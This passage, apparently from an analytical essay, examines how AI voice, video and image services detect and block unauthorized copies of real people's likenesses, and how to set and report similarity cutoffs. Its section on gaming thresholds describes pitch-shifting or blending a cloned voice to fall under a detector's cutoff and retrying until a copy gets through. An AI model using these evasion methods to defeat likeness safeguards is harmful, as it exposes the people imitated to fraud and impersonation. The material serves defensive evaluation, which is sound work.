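Among these companies' documents, only OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a model that listens and speaks, reports error rates for voice matching. During testing, the model occasionally answered in the user's own voice. OpenAI responded by allowing only preset voices made with actors and adding a classifier that compares the output with the chosen preset while the model is speaking. If the voice doesn't match, the system blocks the output.

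In English, the classifier's recall was 1.0, so it caught every deviation in the test. Its precision was 0.96, so 4% of its alarms were false. In other languages, precision was 0.95. OpenAI says the classifier catches all "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice, but doesn't say how large a deviation has to be to count, how many clips it tested or what share of them deviated.

Precision depends on the share of conversations that contain a deviation. If half the test conversations contained one, a precision of 0.96 means that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the normal ones. If only one conversation in 1,000 contained a deviation, only about 2% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

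The classifier compares each output with one approved voice, so it needs no gallery of protected people. But it can't detect whether the approved voice itself resembles a real person, so Sky would have passed whenever a user had chosen it.

OpenAI's later voice model, GPT-Live, also uses preset voices in ChatGPT, with safeguards against imitating real people, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Testers also tested the model without the product's safeguards, probing for voice cloning and impersonation. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the model's behaviour in these areas as "policy-compliant by default", but doesn't report how many attempts the testers made or how they judged resemblance.

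Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can copy a speaker's voice from a recording, but OpenAI requires a second recording in which the same person reads a fixed consent sentence. It rejects the request if the speakers don't match. Microsoft also requires a spoken consent statement, which includes the speaker's name and the company's. These rules rely on consent, but checking that both recordings come from the same person still requires a cutoff for how similar the voices must be, which OpenAI doesn't disclose.

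The other way to create a voice is to describe it in words. This requires no consent recording, but OpenAI tells customers not to ask for an imitation of a named person. It also warns that the resulting voices may not be unique. A rule about requests can't prevent coincidental resemblance. In Kato's experiment, 12% to 17% of voices invented from descriptions matched a real actor.

ElevenLabs says it blocks the cloning of celebrities and other high-risk voices. OPB's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024) describes a test that year in which a British nonprofit tried to clone the voices of eight politicians with six tools. ElevenLabs blocked the five American and British politicians but generated voices for others. A list of famous people also doesn't protect private individuals, whose voices can be cloned from a voicemail.

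When OpenAI launched the video generator Sora 2, it blocked videos of real people unless they had consented through a feature called cameo. *Creating with Sora safely* says this consent covered appearance and voice, and that people could withdraw it at any time. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that the safeguards caught 98.4% of sexual videos that used someone's likeness and correctly allowed 97.6% of harmless ones. These figures measure how well the software recognized sexual content. The card doesn't report how often the software failed to recognize a real person.

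For still images, OpenAI moved in 2025 from blanket restrictions on public figures to letting them opt out, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports tests of two models with prompts written to produce forbidden images. Its "Other" category includes compromising depictions of real people, religious satire, and attempts to bypass the safeguards. In that category, 1.64% of prompts to one model and 1.53% to the other produced an unsafe image that the safeguards would have let through to the user. It is not clear how many of those images depicted a real person.

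YouTube has to handle videos generated by other companies' software. People who sign up for its likeness detection provide an identity document and a short video of their face, and YouTube searches new uploads for that face. The person reviews the possible matches, which may include genuine footage, and can ask YouTube to remove a video. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) notes that a request doesn't guarantee removal, since YouTube allows parody and satire.

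YouTube began opening its likeness detection service to all adults in May 2026, according to Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026). By November, the service could also block matching videos (Rijo, *Likeness detection*, 2026). Voice detection came later than face detection. Macdonald's *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (2026) described voice in September as an extra layer to make matches more accurate, while Stout's *Made on YouTube 2026* described it as still to come. On December 4, Diab's *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026) announced that YouTube now detects AI-simulated singing voices.

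| Service | How it handles likeness | Cutoff given? | Error rates given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o voice (2024) | Compares output with the chosen preset voice | No | Yes, without the sample size |
| GPT-Live (2026) | Uses preset voices; testers tried to get around them | No | None for imitation |
| OpenAI's custom voices | Matches a consent recording, or forbids requests for imitation | No | No |
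| ElevenLabs | Blocks cloning of celebrity and other high-risk voices | No | No |
| Sora 2 at launch (2025) | Required the consent of the person shown | No | Only for harmful content |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Checks prompts and images against its policies | No | Only mixed with other categories |
| YouTube | Matches uploads with enrolled people, who then review them | No | No |

### Weighing a false block against a miss

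A similarity cutoff should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an output reproduces a real person without permission. If the developer blocks the output, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and if it allows the output, it makes a mistake with probability *p*. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false block

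which rearranges to

*p* > cost of a false block / (cost of a false block + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false block, the cutoff probability is 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%. The developer should then block some outputs that are probably innocent. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to measure either harm on its own. The exact ratio is a judgement, but a developer can check how much it changes the cutoff, which is 4.8% for a ratio of 20 and 1% for a ratio of 100.

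The rule needs a probability, and a cosine similarity isn't one. To get from one to the other, the developer needs a likelihood ratio and an estimate of how common unauthorized copies are. Suppose one request in 1,000 produces a copy, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. A probability of 1/51 corresponds to odds of 1 to 50, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed

(1/50) / (1/999) ≈ 20

The developer should block at a score of 0.55, which gave a ratio of about 20 on the invented calibration line used earlier. If only one request in 100,000 produces a copy, the ratio has to exceed about 2,000 and the cutoff rises to 0.75. Both cases use the same network and weigh errors the same way, so a cutoff borrowed from another product can be wrong even if both products use the same software.

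### When most alarms are wrong

A hypothetical service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 produce unauthorized replicas. Its detector catches 95% of the replicas and wrongly flags 1% of the other outputs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Other outputs | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or about 9%, are correct, but the detector is still well worth having if a false block counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed replica as 50. Without the detector, the 1,000 replicas would cause 50,000 units of harm. Using it reduces the total to 12,490, with 2,500 from the 50 missed replicas and 9,990 from the false blocks.

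The conclusion changes if replicas are rarer. At 100 replicas per million requests, the detector catches 95 and wrongly flags about 10,000 other outputs, so under 1% of flagged outputs are replicas. Blocking every flagged output would cost about 10,250, about twice as much as letting every replica through. The break-even point is about 210 replicas per million.

The 9% is also an average over all alarms. Outputs that score far above the cutoff are more likely to be replicas than outputs just above it, some of which may have less than a 2% chance of being replicas. A detector can therefore save money overall and still have its cutoff in the wrong place. The developer should check the outputs near the cutoff separately.

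Developers rarely know how many replicas there are, because they see only the ones they catch or somebody reports. They can estimate the number by having people review a random sample of unflagged outputs. Replicas are rare among these outputs, so developers need either a large sample or one that includes more of the outputs with fairly high scores. If they choose the second, they have to correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

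### Four uses and the threshold each needs

The right cutoff depends on what happens after a match. The costs here are illustrative.

| Use | Cost of a false match | Cost of a miss | Ratio | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking live output | An innocent conversation breaks off | Someone obtains a copied voice | 1 : 50 | 2% |
| Vetting a product's default voice | The developer has to record another actor | Millions of users hear the resemblance | 1 : 500 | 0.2% |
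| Testing a model before release | The developer delays or restricts a safe model | A model that copies people goes on sale | Depends on the product | No single probability; the test sets a limit on the failure rate |
| Ruling on a complaint | Lawful work disappears, or a developer is wrongly blamed | A copy stays in circulation | 1 : 1 | 50% |

Blocking live output is the only one of these uses in which software has to decide within moments. False alarms also accumulate fastest here, so the developer should make them disrupt the user as little as possible. For example, switching back to the preset voice mid-sentence is less annoying than ending the conversation.

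A default voice needs a different kind of test. The developer may know which actor recorded it but still needs to find out whether the public will hear someone else. A verifier that correctly distinguishes the actor from a film star would miss the problem if listeners still heard the film star. A similarity score can rarely show that the probability of listeners hearing someone else is below 0.2%. But a product has only a few default voices, so the developer can run an open-naming study for each one, using similarity scores to choose which well-known people to include in the comparison.

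In a release test, the result is a rate over many attempts rather than a decision about one output, so the detector's own errors have to be removed from it. If the detector catches a share *s* of copies and wrongly flags a share *f* of other outputs, then

true rate = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With the detector above, a model that never copies anyone would still trigger alarms in about 1% of attempts. A model that triggers alarms in 3% of attempts therefore has an estimated true copying rate of (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01), or about 2.1%. The developer should set the acceptable rate before the test, since it is easy to find reasons to accept any result afterward.

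A complaint comes with evidence that no automatic filter has, such as training records or a casting call. If wrongly upholding a complaint is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the cutoff is a 50% probability that the complaint is true. This corresponds to the usual standard in American civil cases, that a claim is more likely true than not. A platform should require a higher probability before closing someone's account. If wrongly closing an account is nine times as bad as wrongly leaving it open, the cutoff is 90%.

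Complaints also need a different estimate of how common copies are. The one-in-1,000 figure for ordinary requests doesn't apply, because someone who complains has usually noticed a resemblance already. A watermark can help establish which company's system made a clip, but it can't show whom the voice resembles. OpenAI has added a watermark to supported GPT-Live audio since July 2026.

### Two cutoffs with human review between them

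A single cutoff can treat an output with a 3% probability of being a copy the same way as one with a 99% probability. A developer can instead use two cutoffs, allowing outputs below the lower one, blocking those above the upper one, and sending the rest to a human reviewer.

The cost rule gives both cutoffs. Suppose a review costs 0.2, a false block costs 1, a miss costs 50, and reviewers never make mistakes. Review is better than allowing an output if 50*p* > 0.2, so the lower cutoff is a probability of 0.4%. Review is better than blocking if 1 − *p* > 0.2, so the upper cutoff is 80%. With one copy per 1,000 requests and the same calibration line, these cutoffs correspond to scores of about 0.48 and 0.78.

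Real reviewers do make mistakes. In VIPBench, a majority of listeners answered "different" for 26% of the pairs with a clone of the same speaker. Suppose reviewers clear 20% of copies and block 10% of innocent outputs. The expected cost of a review is then

0.2 + 50 × 0.2*p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)

and the cutoffs move to about 0.75% and 6.4%, or scores of 0.51 and 0.60. The upper cutoff falls so far because a reviewer who clears a copy causes an expensive miss. Unless reviewers are very accurate, then, a developer with these costs should block fairly doubtful outputs automatically and give reviewers only a narrow band.

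Reviewers also need to be able to handle the volume. In the service with a million requests, suppose the lower cutoff stays where the single cutoff was, and the upper one blocks 600 replicas and 100 innocent outputs. The reviewers then receive the other 350 flagged replicas and 9,890 innocent outputs. With perfect reviewers, the total cost is 4,648: 100 for false blocks, 2,048 for reviews and 2,500 for the 50 replicas that the lower cutoff misses. With the fallible reviewers it is 9,137, still less than the 12,490 for blocking every flagged output.

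A reviewer who sees 28 non-replicas for every replica may start to clear everything. The developer can mix in known replicas to measure how often reviewers miss them. Reviewers should also hear several reference recordings from different days, and should not see the score.

Live conversations can't wait for a reviewer. For outputs in the middle band, the software could immediately switch to a preset voice and, if the user has agreed, save a short clip for later review, which can improve the cutoffs. When a customer wants to create a new voice, the service can wait for the reviewer's decision before making the voice available.

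### Calibrating the cutoffs on synthetic speech

Cutoffs set on genuine recordings don't carry over to synthetic speech, as VIPBench and Kato's clones showed. The developer therefore needs copies and non-copies from its own system, just as it would to calculate a likelihood ratio between synthetic voices. It can clone the voices of several hundred consenting people for the copies, and use voices based on sound-alikes or invented from descriptions for the non-copies.

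A calibration set usually contains a far higher proportion of copies than ordinary use does. If half of its examples are copies and the fitted model gives an output a 95% probability of being a copy, the odds are 19 to 1, but only for that mixture. With one copy per 1,000 requests, the odds become 19 × (1/999), and the probability falls to about 1.9%, just below the 2% cutoff. Skipping this correction can easily lead to blocking many innocent users.

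As in forensic validation, the people in the calibration set shouldn't appear in the set used to measure error rates. The developer should repeat the calibration and error measurement when it changes the speech model or the speaker-verification network, and check the results separately for different languages and accents. OpenAI acknowledged that its classifier might disconnect more non-English conversations than necessary, although the published precision for them was only one percentage point lower than for English.

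### How many trials a test needs

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get a model to reproduce someone, and all of them fail. That still allows a true success rate *p* of about 1% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the four presenters in Greene's case:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

which gives a *p* of 0.99%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Even one success in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

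The same arithmetic applies to the recall of 1.0 in the GPT-4o card. The classifier could miss up to 3% of deviations if OpenAI tested 100 of them, or up to 0.3% if it tested 1,000. Readers can't tell which limit applies without the number of trials.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts per category in the Images 2.5 card either, but the percentages allow a rough estimate. Those for extremism, where neither of the new models showed an unsafe image, are consistent with a set of 39 prompts. If that is right, the reported 0.00% is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. The figures for the category that includes depictions of real people are consistent with a set of roughly 914 prompts, of which 15 led to an unsafe image with one model. That gives a range of about 1.0% to 2.7% for the true rate, so the difference from the other model's 14 images is not meaningful. OpenAI warns in the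 card that differences in sample size affect the precision of its results.

The attempts also have to be independent. If testers choose ten people and make 30 attempts for each, they learn little about anyone else. With *m* attempts per person and a correlation *r* between the results for the same person, the effective number of attempts is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. If *r* is 0.2, the divisor is 6.8, so the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 44 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to almost 7%. Making one attempt for each of 300 people is much more informative.

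A failure rate that sounds small can affect many people. OpenAI says that over 150 million people a week speak to ChatGPT, a figure that includes dictation. If 100 million of them each had one voice conversation a week and one in 100,000 conversations went wrong, 1,000 people a week would hear a voice they shouldn't. Confirming a rate that low before release would take 300,000 independent trials without a failure, which is impractical, so a developer has to keep measuring after release.

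The rate in a release test also differs from the rate in ordinary use. Testers trying to break a safeguard should succeed more often than ordinary users do by accident, but a determined attacker may find a weakness the testers missed. OpenAI states in the Images 2.5 card that its deliberately difficult prompts don't represent normal traffic.

### The case against a numerical threshold

If a cutoff is published, people can work out how much to change a copy to get below it. Someone who wants to imitate an actress could raise the pitch of a voice clone, or blend in another voice, until the similarity score is just low enough. An attacker who doesn't know the cutoff can still keep trying. If a detector catches 95% of copies and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one copy through. Developers could also evade the threshold by training a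 voice to score just below it.

The best response to gaming is to publish the error rates and calibration method but share the exact cutoff and network only with outside evaluators. The service can also limit repeated attempts and count failures per attacker instead of per output. The results can be checked with a second network not used in training or filtering, and with occasional listener studies. These measures make gaming harder but don't end it, and secrecy means that people whose work is blocked can't check whether the filter made a mistake.

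Parody is harder to handle with a cutoff because a similarity score doesn't measure purpose. The score can't distinguish a fraudulent phone call in a politician's voice from a sketch in the same voice. When someone asks YouTube to remove a matching video, YouTube separately considers whether it is parody or satire. This judgment is more difficult for a company that generates speech, because it may not know how the customer will use the recording.

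The cost rule can partly account for this. If a company assigns a cost of 25 to blocking political satire and 50 to missing a harmful copy, its cutoff for clearly satirical requests rises from 2% to 33%. The higher cutoff lets through more doubtful resemblances, but a close imitation will still exceed it. For close imitations, the company needs a rule about what is permissible, which can't be derived from a similarity score. It also has to expect that people who want to deceive others will label their requests as satire.

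A threshold is also unfair to people with common voices. An actress who naturally sounds like a protected star could find that a service refuses to clone her own voice. A consent check is a good solution. If she reads the consent sentence and the output matches her recordings, the service has an explanation for the resemblance and can let her proceed, perhaps after checking that nobody chose her because she sounds like the star. Someone could cheat the consent check by having a clone made elsewhere read a fixed sentence, but requiring a live reading of a new sentence for each request would make that harder.

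Consent doesn't help with missed clones. Adjusting the cutoff for each protected person gives everyone a similar false match rate, but makes clones of people with ordinary voices harder to catch. A company can equalize either false match rates or miss rates across people, but usually not both with the same network. It should at least report which it chose.

To protect people from having their voices copied, a company has to collect and store a gallery of their voices, which creates a new target for theft and misuse. YouTube keeps each enrolled person's name, face video and likeness template for up to three years after they last sign in, unless they withdraw. According to Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection to be used in AI*, experts worried that Google's general privacy policy left room for it to train AI models on such data. YouTube replied that it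 never does so. Malwarebytes reports a broader concern that such services could make it normal to give biometric data to large technology companies.

Enrolment can be voluntary, and a company can delete the data on request. YouTube also discards the scans of faces that match nobody who has enrolled. But people who don't enrol get no protection from the search, and they may include those with the best reasons to distrust the company. A product with a few preset voices can avoid the dilemma by comparing its output with those voices, as OpenAI's classifier does, but a service that lets customers create any voice has no such list.

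These objections rule out using a single public number to decide every case. Thresholds are still unavoidable, since any automatic filter has one, and so does a consent system that has to match two recordings. These systems have error rates whether or not the company publishes them.

### A template for reporting results

The Images 2.5 card is a good example in some respects. OpenAI defines each outcome, explains that the prompts are adversarial, compares the new models with an older one, and marks which differences are statistically significant. A report on likeness should also state the number of trials, explain how the cutoffs were calibrated, and give separate figures for reproducing real people.

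The example entries below are for an invented speech model that creates voices from written descriptions. The testers asked it for the voices of 300 people by name.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Listeners who know the person would take the output for that person |
| System tested | Model version 2.1, with all safeguards on, in October |
| Attempts | 300 public figures, one attempt each; no failed outputs removed |
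| Reference recordings | Five per person, from different days |
| Network | Name and version; the developer didn't train the model against it |
| Cutoffs | Review from 0.51, block from 0.60; set on synthetic voices of 400 other people |
| Misses at the lower cutoff | 10 of 200 known copies, or 5% (95% range: 2.7–9.0%) |
| False alarms at the lower cutoff | 20 of 2,000 other synthetic voices, or 1% (0.6–1.5%) |
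| Uneven errors | Both rates by sex, language and accent, and for the ten people with the most false matches |
| Result | Three outputs reached the lower cutoff; a listener panel confirmed none as a copy |
| Upper limit on the true rate | About 1% at 95% confidence, before allowing for the panel's own mistakes |
| Assumptions about use | One copy per 1,000 requests; a miss costs 50 times as much as a false block |
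| Alarms expected to be right | About 9% |
| Consent and parody | Consenting speakers exempt after a live check; a person reviews requests for satire |
| Not tested | Private individuals, singing, and attackers who make repeated attempts |
| Next test | When the model or network changes, or after six months |
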